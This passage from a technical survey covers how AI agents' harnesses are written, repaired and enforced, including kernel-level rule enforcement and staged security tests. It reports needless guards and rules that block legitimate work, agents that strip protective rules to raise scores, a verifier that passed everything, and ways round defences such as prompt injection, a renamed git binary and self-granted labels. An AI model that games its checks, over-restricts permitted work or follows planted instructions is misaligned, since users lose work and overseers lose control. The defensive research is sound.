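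The second number is somewhat inflated, since choosing the largest of three gains favors lucky results. Lin and colleagues also counted how often agents used the skills they had. On SkillsBench, Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 96% of its runs, and Qwen3-32B in 25%. Another model judged that, after opening a skill, Opus followed it 76% of the time and Qwen3-32B 14%. Qwen3-235B opened skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time.

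Qwen3-32B's adherence to a skill, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after the model opened it to 0.13 by the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. A text rule that applies at the last step, such as a final check before sending something, is therefore least reliable in the weakest models, whoever wrote it.

*HarnessX* (2026) reports the reverse pattern, with the weakest model gaining the most. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, revisions raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 11.2. The most likely explanation is that the revisions took a different form. HarnessX can insert small programs that run at fixed points, for example before every tool call, and these work even if the model does not account for them. Lin and colleagues allowed changes only to text that the model had to read and follow.

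### Which drafter for which work

People still write better harnesses than agents do for software repair, hard web searches and specialised office work, although the gap in search nearly closed in the experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. People also do better when the harness requires knowledge that is not in the code or the traces. Agents write better harnesses in unfamiliar settings that give quick, detailed feedback. They may also do better in machine-learning experiments, but the evidence there is a comparison with a single human-written reference. For routine revisions to instructions, a cheap model with the full traces will probably do about as well as an expensive one. Someone other than the drafter should choose the final version, using tasks the drafter has not seen.

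Task scores do not measure whether a restriction protects anyone. The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for general tasks removes passwords from the agent's output and stops the agent from sending emails that the user wanted only as drafts. Sol added these sensible constraints without specific instructions. But a pass rate does not measure how many unwanted emails the guard stopped or how many legitimate ones it blocked. According to Huang and colleagues, the part of the harness that was supposed to verify the agent's work let everything through, and the harness still had the highest overall score of the nine.

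A useful restriction can even lower an agent's benchmark score. Suppose a rule prevents one disastrous deletion in every 10,000 runs but slows the agent slightly in all the others. In a test with 448 tasks, the deletion would most likely never occur, while the delay might make the agent fail a task or two. An agent that revised its harness to raise its score on that test would tend to remove the rule.

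## Whether rules should be written for specific failures

Many engineers would write a rule against a disastrous deletion only after an agent had deleted something. Hashimoto (2026) gave an early description of the underlying habit, fixing the harness after every mistake, in *My AI Adoption Journey*. For simple mistakes, such as running the wrong command, he added a line to AGENTS.md. For others he wrote tools, such as scripts that take screenshots, so that the agent could check its own work. He reports that every line in the AGENTS.md file of Ghostty, his terminal program, was added because of a bad behaviour he had seen, and that the file almost completely ended those behaviours.

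Two months later, Osmani turned the habit into a maxim that an engineer should add a constraint only after a real failure, and remove it only when a capable model has made it redundant. If he accidentally accepted a change in which the agent had commented out a test, he would add a line to AGENTS.md, a hook that searches each change for skipped tests, and an instruction telling the reviewing agent to block them. He argues for waiting because every line competes for the model's attention, so rules against imagined dangers weaken the rules that matter. He makes an exception for any "hard external constraint", which presumably includes laws and contracts.

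The alternative is to set general limits before anyone knows how the agent will fail. A company might give an agent read-only access to a database because the agent's job is to write reports, even though no agent there has ever damaged the data.

### What a rule saves and costs

Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 1 run in 200, and each mistake takes 120 minutes to put right. A rule that prevents it saves an average of 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6 minutes a run. Suppose the rule also blocks a legitimate action in 1 run in 20, and each false block wastes 5 minutes. That costs 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 minutes a run, so the rule is worth having. In general, a rule pays for itself if

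`p × L > q × c`

where `p` is how often the failure would happen without the rule, `L` is what each failure costs, `q` is how often the rule blocks something legitimate, and `c` is what each false block costs. The formula assumes that the rule catches every failure. In this example it would still pay if it caught 42% of them.

If someone imagined the failure and it never happens, the rule saves no time but still takes 0.25 minutes a run, or about 42 hours over 10,000 runs. The example rule breaks even at one failure in 480 runs, so if a better model makes the mistake only once in 1,000 runs, the rule takes more time than it saves.

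The maxim is weak when a failure is rare but very harmful. If the mistake destroys 1,000 hours of work instead of two, the same arithmetic shows that the rule is worthwhile even if the failure happens only once in 240,000 runs. A team that has completed 1,000 runs without seeing the failure can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 330. The team's record therefore cannot show whether the rule is worthwhile, and someone has to decide based on the size of the possible harm.

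### Limits set in advance

The best-known general limit is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in a 1975 paper. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can work out which permissions each one needs. Limiting permissions this way protects even against failures that nobody has thought of, because an agent cannot misuse a password it never receives.

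Many systems have more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more than they needed. Removing an unused permission causes few false blocks, so it can be worthwhile even if no failure has occurred. Restricting permissions is harder for general-purpose agents, whose tasks vary so much that a tight limit will eventually block legitimate work.

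Least privilege does little to stop an agent from misusing a permission its task requires. A coding agent must be able to edit tests, and the same permission lets it comment out a failing one. Osmani's rule catches that mistake, which a limit on file access would miss. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with no access to confidential files might be able to approve someone else's access.

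A general limit can also be too blunt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, what it may do with each one and how much data comes back. It also recommends judging these limits by how often they block legitimate actions and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

Some advance rules only postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user requested. One group wrote rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required approval for actions with certain consequences. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 required approval. In that group, 148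 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them after the participant approved them. Writing rules in advance did not by itself protect better than approving each action separately.

Writing rules for specific failures is hard to defend when the first failure could be catastrophic. Early aircraft designers flew a plane until they found a problem or it crashed, then fixed the fault and flew again. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, this "fly-fix-fly" approach worked best with low, slow aircraft. It was unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time. System safety grew out of that need. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives the discipline's aims as preventing foreseeable accidents and minimising the effects of unforeseen ones.

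Hashimoto's habit applies fly-fix-fly to software. It suits a coding agent whose changes a developer can undo, but not an agent that can wipe a hospital's records or send money abroad. Supporters of the maxim can fairly reply that another company's accident or a staged attack also counts as evidence, so the failure need not happen in their own live system. But this evidence covers only dangers that someone has already met or thought to stage.

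### From a failed run to a repair

It is seldom obvious from a failed run which rule was missing. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, a system that traces a failure to the part of the harness that allowed it. Weakness mining in Self-Harness also groups failures by cause, but HarnessFix connects each failure to particular files and settings.

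In one AppWorld task, an agent had to request a payment through a simulated version of Venmo. The agent had read documentation that listed the recipient's email address as required, but it left the address out and the call failed. The harness suppressed the error, treated the step as a success and let the agent declare the task complete.

HarnessFix divides the repair among four agents. One turns the trace into a list of steps and notes what each step changed, where its information came from and which part of the harness governed it. Another works backwards from the final step to the cause. In this case it finds the missing address, the hidden error and the lack of any payment request. It then merges this diagnosis with similar ones from other runs, because a single failure may be a fluke.

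A third agent writes the patch. It must choose a type of repair, such as limiting retries or checking a tool's inputs, from a list the researchers compiled from the development records of 30 open-source agents. In the Venmo case, the patch makes the harness report errors and keep a task open until there is evidence of the intended change. The patch may not change the task data or the answers used for scoring. The last agent tests the patch on separate tasks and rejects it if it fails to reduce the flaw or breaks too many tasks that used to succeed.

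In the main comparison, GPT-5 mini did both the tasks and the repairs. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best human-designed alternative | After HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 43.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 45.3 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
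| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 17.6 | 22.5 | 26.5 |

The repairs added 6.3 to 18.4 points to the starting harnesses. They beat the human-designed alternatives, including some weaker ones not in the table, by 1.9 to 10.0 points. The lead is fewer than two tasks out of 90 on AppWorld and about one out of 34 on Terminal-Bench. HarnessFix also had other tasks from each benchmark to learn from, which the alternatives apparently did not. People had written the starting harnesses too, so the experiment shows that agents can repair an engineer's work, which is easier than replacing it.

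Careful diagnosis accounts for much of the gain. Three people labelled the step responsible for each of 80 failed runs. HarnessFix picked the same step in 85% of them, compared with 55% when it had only the raw trace. Without the diagnosis stage, the GAIA score reached only 51.1. When Chen and colleagues allowed changes only to prompts, the Terminal-Bench score rose by only one point. Many of the failures needed a change in the software and would not have been fixed by adding a line to an instruction file.

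The repairs were partly specific to the model. The GAIA harness repaired with GPT-5 mini also raised four other models' scores by 5.5 to 9.5 points, but those models gained 14.5 to 17.7 points in the main tests of HarnessFix.

### Building a safety harness from staged attacks

HarnessFix mostly repairs failures to finish a task. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to security, where the failures are successful attacks staged in simulated systems. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful, such as a transfer above an approved limit. An indirect attack is a prompt injection.

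Agents separate from the governed agent write this harness. The Designer drafts a security policy and a program that enforces it. The Criticizer looks for rules that a trivial change would defeat, such as one that depends on a file's name. After the tests, the Analyzer sorts the successful attacks and the blocked legitimate tasks by cause, and the Designer tries again. The governed agent contributes only its behaviour, which the others learn from. A specification fixed beforehand lists the tools, the trusted sources and the security requirements, so the agents writing the harness do not choose their own standard.

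The researchers ran this process separately for five models in three domains: file management, finance and telecom customer service. They compared the 15 resulting harnesses with three expert-designed defences that did not change between models or domains. The figures are average percentages on tasks the optimiser had not seen.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
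|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 40.4 | 83.1 |
| DRIFT | 49.3 | 35.2 | 77.1 |
| CaMeL | 44.3 | 31.1 | 69.7 |
| Progent | 14.7 | 6.3 | 56.4 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 12.6 | 7.4 | 79.8 |

The average success rate across both kinds of attack fell from 45.6% to 10.0%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 points. Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges, stopped about as many attacks but lowered performance on those tasks by 26.7 points. A general limit can interfere this much with ordinary work when nobody fits it to the setting. The experts' defences were fixed, so the comparison does not show that an optimiser would beat experts who could also tailor theirs.

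Some results were also worse than the averages suggest. When DeepSeek V4-Flash managed files, 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded. On another benchmark, the success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% when the attacker could revise each attack up to 16 times.

Early in the search, the rules blocked one route at a time, such as an upload command or a copy into a hidden folder. Later drafts replaced these with a single rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the locations the task names, which also stopped routes the optimiser had not encountered. In another harness, a hidden instruction changed a user's order to buy shares into an order to sell them. The harness blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy, without having to detect the hidden instruction.

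So a rule written in response to a specific failure can cover more than that failure. Some of the harnesses even blocked dangerous combinations of actions. One finance harness let the agent sell an asset or pay an outside account, but not both, because together the two actions could drain the customer's money.

The Criticizer, which never saw the test attacks, the earlier results or the Designer's reasoning, was essential. When Li, Ma and colleagues removed it, the harnesses did at least as well on the attacks used for the search, but their scores on new tasks fell by an average of 19.5 points. The score subtracts successful attacks from completed tasks.

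### Failures that never happened

A reviser that looks for failures may find one that does not exist. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested this with a simple board game in which the correct response was to add nothing. They showed a model the records of twelve games and offered it four guards, small checks that run at fixed points. One guard blocked "special-rule violations", but the only violation it could catch was illegal castling, which could not occur unless the researchers inserted it by hand. Every move was labelled legal or illegal, so a program could check any violation the model cited.

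Five models each made 12 attempts on each kind of record.

| Records shown to the model | Attempts that added the guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling inserted by the researchers | 60 of 60 |
| All moves legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All moves legal, some games repeat a square | 15 of 60 |

In the last case, the models wrote that playing the same square twice broke a special rule, but the game had no such rule and every move they cited was labeled "legal". GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 errors and two models made none, so the overall rate of 25% depends heavily on which models were tested.

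The models invented the violation only when three conditions held together:

- The records contained a pattern that resembled a familiar rule. Repetition matters in many board games. When the researchers planted other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, the models added the guard in none of 180 attempts.
- Nobody had told the model that the list of rules was complete. One sentence saying so reduced the errors to none in 60.
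- The instructions assumed that something had gone wrong. They described "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. Neutral wording also reduced the errors to none in 60.

These conditions are common outside the laboratory. People usually ask a reviser to fix failures, and they can rarely promise that they have listed every rule.

Neutral wording was not enough to keep out the needless guard when the model revised the harness repeatedly and could add guards but never remove them. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 harnesses contained the guard, although the prompt showed that the existing harness had a perfect score. A score based on failures cannot reveal such a guard, because the guard changes nothing. Requiring each revision to raise the score helped, but in 2 of 60 cases the model added the guard in the same revision as useful repairs.

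The proposed remedy, warrant-aware acceptance, requires the model to cite a run in which the failure happened. A program then checks that the failure is real and that the guard would have prevented it. With this requirement, all 60 harnesses gained the useful repairs and none gained the needless guard.

Moves in a board game are unusually easy to check, as they were when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code to reject illegal ones. The needless guard was also harmless in that setting. In ordinary work, a needless rule against repeating an action could block a sensible second attempt without preventing any failure.

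### Rules that fit only the practice tasks

Another reviser may respond to a real failure with a rule that is too narrow. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of overfitting wipes out the gains. Four earlier methods revised the same starting harness on a set of legal tasks, and the researchers then ran the revised harnesses unchanged on three other benchmarks of office work. Their own method is RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the tasks. The table gives changes in points from the starting harness.

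| Method | Practice tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +3.9 |

RRSI, the method with the smallest gain in practice, had the largest gain elsewhere. It makes changes harder to keep. A critic reads each proposed edit before testing and rejects any that contains the names, values or answers of particular tasks. Each proposal may contain fewer edits as the rounds go on, which makes it easier to see what each edit did. The system also runs the unchanged harness several times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and it ignores gains smaller than that.

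An edit that passes these checks must still justify its running cost. RRSI accepts it only if

`ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS`

where `ΔC` is the proportional increase in the amount of text the model processes, `ΔS` is the gain in score, and the two constants set how much extra cost a given gain can justify. A pruner then marks for deletion any part of the harness that has not recently produced a gain. With all these restrictions removed, the score on the practice tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3.

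Even RRSI's gains shrink on unfamiliar work. Its largest gain on a familiar benchmark was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, though the model already solved 76.8% of those tasks and had less room to improve. The largest gain on any unfamiliar benchmark was 4.7 points, with Claude Opus 4.8 on JobBench.

HarnessCompass, the system presented in *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), accepts only general rules. Its revising agent may not write a rule that mentions a particular task, test or file. Each rule must state when it applies, in terms that make sense for a project the agent has never seen. In the system prompt's example, "Widen this branch to handle a second format" addresses only one task, while a usable rule would tell the agent to fix shared code when it sends a wrong value to several places,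 and otherwise to keep the fix local.

The revising agent practised on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers kept the other 450 hidden. With GPT-5.4 doing the tasks, this restriction alone raised the success rate on the hidden tasks from 51.6% to 58.4%. The full method reached 60.4%. AHE, which had no such restriction and ran for four times as many rounds, reached 54.7%. For the same reason, Xu mixed five benchmarks in every round so that each edit had to suit them all.

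A good rule probably covers every route to the same harm and little else. A rule that is too general would bring back the problem Osmani wanted to avoid. In one EvoSafeHarness run, a broad safety policy stopped no attacks that more precise checks had missed and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 10 points, so the search removed it.

### Retiring a rule

Osmani's maxim also requires engineers to remove rules that a better model no longer needs, as Anthropic's engineers did with the context resets. Few teams seem to do this regularly. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) attributes the growth of instruction files partly to rules that lack stated reasons. A later developer who cannot tell why a line is there has little basis for deleting it, since neither age nor lack of use makes a rule obsolete.

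People add a rule after an incident, but *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) points out that nothing signals when a new model has made the rule unnecessary. The paper recommends recording which model caused the failure and when to test again. After an upgrade, the harness would repeat the original task with the rule switched off. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the old mistake in all three runs, so that rule was still needed.

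*Cortex* (2026) describes a harness with four rules and skills, developed for Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness raised that model's success rate by 66.7 points. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, it added only 5.6 points, which could be chance, and tests showed that two of the four items were no longer needed. The same tests with Haiku showed that all four were still needed for that model.

Repeating one task is a poor way to test for a rare mistake, though it works well for a frequent one. In the worked example, the rule stops being worthwhile once the failure rate without it drops below 1 in 480. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a team would need to run the task about 1,440 times without the rule and see no failures.

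A useful rule may also look redundant because no test covers a situation where it matters. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that can stream video from a camera in someone's living room. Its instructions include technical tips and a rule that requires consent. If every test uses a household that has already consented, removing either the tips or the rule leaves the score unchanged. The tips may be redundant, but the tests never included a case where the consent rule would apply. RRSI's pruner would have the same problem with such a rule, because it looks for recent gains in score.

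### Spotting, confirming and retiring

The governed agent is often well placed to spot a failure in the harness because it has tried to work under it. HarnessCompass asks the agent what got in its way, both before and after it learns whether it succeeded, and discards any complaint that the trace does not support. Adding these reports helped on the practice tasks but lowered the success rate on hidden tasks from 58.4% to 55.8%. The rate recovered when the system developed software and instruction changes separately and kept only the compatible ones. The agent's account can therefore suggest where to look for a failure, but it is not a reliable reason to change a rule.

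An agent can also fail to notice harm it has caused. It may not know that a message upset a customer or that a file was confidential, and if it has followed a planted instruction, it may mistake the result for success. Users, security staff and monitoring programs have to report these failures.

Someone or something other than the rule's proposer should confirm that the failure is real. In *Phantom Guardrails*, a program with access to the records did this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues infer from their Terminal-Bench experiments that an agent revising a harness probably needs a reliable outside signal of what is correct. Where no program can supply that signal, a person with the full trace has to decide. A separate reviewer also helps judge whether the proposed rule is too narrow, and the Criticizer's results suggest that this reviewer should not see the test cases.

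An agent can do most of the tasks involved in retiring a rule, such as repeating old tasks and counting false blocks, but it needs accurate figures. In another experiment in *Phantom Guardrails*, models given an accurate record of what each guard had achieved removed the useless one 94% of the time. When the researchers mislabelled a useful guard as worthless, the models removed it 96% of the time. Whoever keeps that record therefore strongly influences which rules are kept.

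The deployer is usually better placed than the agent to judge whether a limit is needed to prevent a first catastrophe, because it knows what the agent can reach and how much harm a loss would do. When a new model arrives, the deployer has no past failure to replay. It can stage the dangerous situation in a sandbox, but a few safe runs are weak evidence about a failure that might happen once in 240,000.

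## Whether an agent may tighten its own rules

Some dangers become visible only after work begins. An agent might discover halfway through a task that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. If it then forbids itself to delete anything there, it gains no new power, so there seems little reason to make it wait for approval. This suggests a compromise in which an agent may add to the restrictions it inherits from a higher authority, such as its deployer, but may not remove or weaken them.

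Let `A` be the set of actions that the higher-authority rules allow, and `S` the set that the agent's own rules allow. The agent may do only what lies in both:

`permitted actions = A ∩ S`

An agent may do only what is in both `A`, the set of actions its deployer allows, and `S`, the set its own rules allow, so its own rules can never add permissions. Suppose the deployer allows reading, editing and committing code, and the agent writes rules that allow reading, editing and sending email. It may then read and edit, but it can no longer commit and still cannot send email. If the agent writes no rules, `S` in effect contains everything, so the agent may do exactly what is in `A`. If it starts a sub-agent with rules `S′`, the sub-agent gets `A ∩ S ∩ S′`, and each further layer either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

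*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to evidence. Its specification covers high-risk actions that an AI system proposes, such as bank transfers. A root policy lists the evidence an action needs, `Q_K`, and a lower policy can add its own list, `Q_P`. The action needs valid evidence for everything in `Q_K ∪ Q_P`, so additions to the lower list can only make approval harder. The lower policy may not rename or reinterpret the root policy's requirements. Without that ban, someone could weaken a requirement by redefining its terms, as in Lee and Lee's example of the consignee's name. The specification comes from a security company. The company's tests show that a small version for bank transfers runs as intended, but they do not show that it is secure.

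### From a sentence to a check in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, uses this compromise and enforces the rules in the operating system's kernel. Its rules describe how a program, file or network address may affect a later operation. Here is the full rule for running the tests before committing in a Go project that Claude Code works on.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| `source AGENT = exec "claude"` | Puts the label AGENT on Claude Code |
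| `kill exec "git" "commit"` | Ends any process that launches a commit |
| `if AGENT` | Limits the rule to processes with the label |
| `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0` | Allows the commit after a successful test run |
| `since write "**/*.go"` | Cancels that permission after an edit to a Go file |
| `because "Run go test ./..."` | Gives the agent a message explaining how to comply |

A compiler turns the rule into compact table entries for the kernel, where each label is a single bit. When a labelled process starts another program or writes a file, the new program or file gets the label too. So if Claude writes a script that commits, and a build command later runs it, git still carries the label. The kernel then checks whether a test run has succeeded since the last edit to a Go file. If not, it ends the git process, and a program outside the kernel passes the message to the agent.

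The language has two effects milder than `kill`. A `block` rule refuses an operation before it happens, and a `notify` rule only sends the agent a message. When Codex translated the 607 rules from the survey of instruction files, 66% of the clauses it wrote used `notify`. These clauses leave the agent's permissions unchanged, so most of the translated clauses would not shrink `S`.

Even a precise rule can have gaps. A successful `go test` on one tiny package would allow a commit, even though the instruction in the message is to test everything. A custom Git program with a different name would also bypass a rule that checks for the program name "git".

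### Additions that loosen a rule

Each agent in ActPlane works inside a policy domain, which covers the processes the agent starts. A domain inherits every rule of the domain above it and can add local rules, which apply to the agent and its sub-agents but not to other agents on the same machine.

An addition can still loosen an inherited rule if that rule has an exception. Suppose a deployer forbids the agent from uploading any file without the label "reviewed". If the agent's additions could attach this label to all its files, it could upload them. The formula `A ∩ S` gives no protection if the agent's additions can change `A`. ActPlane therefore has a checker in the kernel that rejects any addition that alters an inherited rule or creates a label that would satisfy an inherited exception.

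However, `A` can legitimately grow during a run. After a successful test, the agent may commit until the next edit, because it has met the rule's condition without changing the rule.

The agent can also lift restrictions it imposed on itself, because ActPlane lets a rule's author disable the rule within the author's own domain. Zheng and colleagues took the idea of self-restriction from two older, stricter systems, Capsicum and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files and other resources. A program cannot undo a Landlock restriction, so the restriction holds even if an attacker later takes over the program. With a similar one-way rule, an agent could give up the ability to send data out before reading unfamiliar web pages. However, a mistaken one-way rule would stay in force until someone restarted the agent.

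### Why the time of loading matters

ActPlane separates trusted from untrusted rules by when they are loaded. A privileged process loads the trusted rules before the agent starts. Whether a person or another AI model wrote them, these rules have higher authority than any the agent adds later.

The agent cannot write to the kernel engine or to the rules already in it. An attacker who takes over the agent, say with an instruction planted in a web page, can make it drop its own rules or never write any, but the inherited rules remain. That is, the attacker can make `S` contain everything, which leaves `A`. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim a safety guarantee only for inherited rules.

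The guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the kernel, and it covers only operations that reach one of ActPlane's checkpoints there. It does not cover the contents of files.

The time at which a rule was loaded is also an imperfect measure of whether it deserves trust. A rule that the agent drafted yesterday gains higher authority if somebody loads it before today's run. So does a draft from a second agent that read a file containing an attacker's instructions. Whoever controls the privileged process approves whatever it loads, even if nobody has read it. Lee and Lee would require outside approval for each draft.

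### What the tests found

The main test of compliance used 38 rules from real projects, with five traces for each rule, three with a violation and two without. An outcome counted as right if the agent changed course after a violation or carried on undisturbed with permitted work. ActPlane got 75.8% of the 190 traces right, compared with 45% to 49% for the three systems that checked prompts or tool calls. A language model judged the outcomes, and people who reviewed some of its verdicts agreed with every one they reviewed. ActPlane scored 77.4% when the researchers repeated the test with a different model.

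Much of the advantage came from the explanations. The agent worked towards compliance after 86 of the 88 violations that ActPlane detected. When a generic refusal replaced the explanation, the system detected almost as many violations, but the agent corrected only 27. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 traces without a violation.

The checks take little time. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's actions took 1.9% longer, and building the Linux kernel, which starts far more processes, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent loses when a rule stops it.

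A separate agent wrote the rules in the compliance test, so none of this tests whether agents restrict themselves sensibly. A trial on 21 coding tasks came closer to testing that. Codex wrote rules for a sub-agent before each task and submitted a total of 110 changes to those rules while the sub-agent worked. Scores for doing what the user asked were 9.9 points higher than in a run with no enforcement, and scores for following other rules were 2.8 points higher. The trial did not separate the effect of the changes from that of the initial rules. Codex was also restricting a sub-agent rather than itself, and a sub-agent cannot lift its parent's rules.

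The best-known result comes from a safety test in which Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to provoke harmful actions, such as copying passwords or wiping a system's configuration. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane had the kernel stop the unsafe action in 78 of them (74%). In the other 28, the harm lay in a message or a file's contents, or took place inside another service where the kernel could not detect it.

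These rules also came from outside the agent. Before each task, a separate Codex agent read the description and wrote a policy, which the researchers loaded as higher authority. The 74% is therefore evidence for having an AI model draft the rules an agent inherits. The test was probably also a favourable case, because the harmful request was part of the task and the description often named the file or command to guard. The policy writer would have no such warning of an instruction hidden in an email that the agent opens an hour later. The policies also fired on 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them.

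### Checking a policy before it loads

ActPlane applies `A` and `S` together while the agent runs. A harness can instead examine the agent's policy beforehand and reject it unless

`S ⊆ A`

Wang and Akella (2026) take this approach with ext, a harness they developed and describe in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*. Agents in ext write policies for their own execution, and a verifier proves that each policy satisfies the specified rules before it loads, so a bad policy fails before it can interrupt any work. The eBPF in the title is a Linux feature, also used by ActPlane, for running small programs inside the kernel. Linux verifies each program before running it, checking, for example, that it cannot run forever.

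Policies in ext cover more than prohibitions. Claude Code and Codex use fixed settings for how much the model reasons and when to condense a long conversation, among other things. Wang and Akella argue that the agent could choose better because it knows the task. In their demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 worked on a social-media server similar to Mastodon with a context limit of 100,000 tokens, once using Claude Code's method of condensing and once using ext's. They conclude that when the conversation is condensed determines whether the build finishes. A single run of each method illustrates the idea but does not measure how often it helps.

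A proof that a policy obeys certain rules does not show that the rules are good. The proof limits an agent only if someone else wrote the rules, because an agent that could edit both the rules and the policy could make any policy pass. In Linux, the developers write the verifier's rules, and a programmer cannot change them by submitting a program. A harness that adopts the verifier also needs someone other than the agent to write the rules.

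The harness described in *L3M* lets agents write new tools for themselves under a similar check. The agent writes a tool as a program in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, and the tool becomes available the next time the agent starts. The harness examines the program's form before processing it further, because processing Lean code can run some of it. It also checks which capabilities the program could use. A tool that passes reaches only what the agent could already reach, so it needs no new permission, and the agent becomes more capable in practice while `A` stays the same.

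Proofs can also cover the way rules combine. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run commands and uses Lean to prove several properties of its policy language. A denial overrides any permission, no combination of rules can bypass a required policy, and rule order makes no difference. These proofs together come close to a machine-checked version of the claim that no choice of `S` enlarges `A`. In *Tether*'s threat model, the agent cannot alter the policy, so a harness that accepted the agent's own rules would still need a checker like ActPlane's.

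Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Suppose the policy lets an agent upload a status report but not the company's inventory. Tether allows the first upload of the report. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command.

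On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The proofs do not cover the interpretation of system calls, which Sistla and colleagues checked by automated testing. Tether also could not block some attacks that broke no rule about data flow, which could include code with a deliberate flaw in its logic.

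### Permissions that change at every step

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that narrows an agent's permissions to suit its task. A policy lists the tool calls the agent may make and the values it may use in them. For example, it may allow chat messages only to Alice. The first policy comes from the user's request, and a language model updates it as new information arrives. In one example, an attacker tries to make the agent email the contents of an inbox to an outside address. The current policy has no rule that permits sending email, so software blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

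If updates could only shrink the policy (`P_{i+1} ⊆ P_i`), an attacker who fooled the updater could at worst stop the agent from working. But the first policy in the example allows only one kind of email search, so the agent could never gain permission to read or reply to a message. The first policy would therefore have to allow everything the task might need, which gives up much of the benefit of starting with few permissions.

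The alternative is to let the updater add permissions inside a fixed outer limit `A`. The agent may then do only what both `A` and the updater's current permissions `P_i` allow, which is `A ∩ P_i`. Because the updater reasons about what has happened during the run as well as about the user's request, text that an attacker planted could lead it to grant permissions within `A`. The outer limit would still hold, provided the updater cannot change it.

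### What tightening can cost

A self-imposed rule cannot give an agent more power, but it can easily stop useful work. If `A` and `S` have nothing in common, the agent is not allowed to do anything. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in Xu's experiments when it wrote a rule that made a whole category of tasks impossible. Li and colleagues found that Progent's restrictions interfered with ordinary work in their tests. They add that a harness strict enough for one model may block too much for another, so an agent that copies a cautious rule from elsewhere may lose useful work for protection it does not need.

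Restrictions can also build up during a long session. Labels in ActPlane are permanent by default, so a process that reads one sensitive file keeps the label and passes it to everything it writes afterwards. Eventually the rules may block work unrelated to the original file.

The formula also leaves out duties. Suppose a hospital requires its agent to report any suspected leak of patient data, and the agent, after a confusing exchange, forbids itself to send messages. It has stayed within `A`, but it can no longer do what the hospital requires. ActPlane's checker looks for changes to inherited rules and would probably let this one through. If `R` is the set of actions that the higher authority may require, a sound scheme also needs

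`R ⊆ S`

so the deployer has to list the actions that the agent may not give up. Otherwise an attacker who cannot get the agent to leak data might still persuade it to ban itself from raising the alarm.

An agent that tightens its own rules can also hinder other agents. A parent's restriction binds every sub-agent it starts, including one whose job needs the forbidden action. Separate domains keep the restriction from applying to unrelated agents, but they don't help an agent waiting for a file that the restricted agent will not write.

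### The inherited rules still need an author

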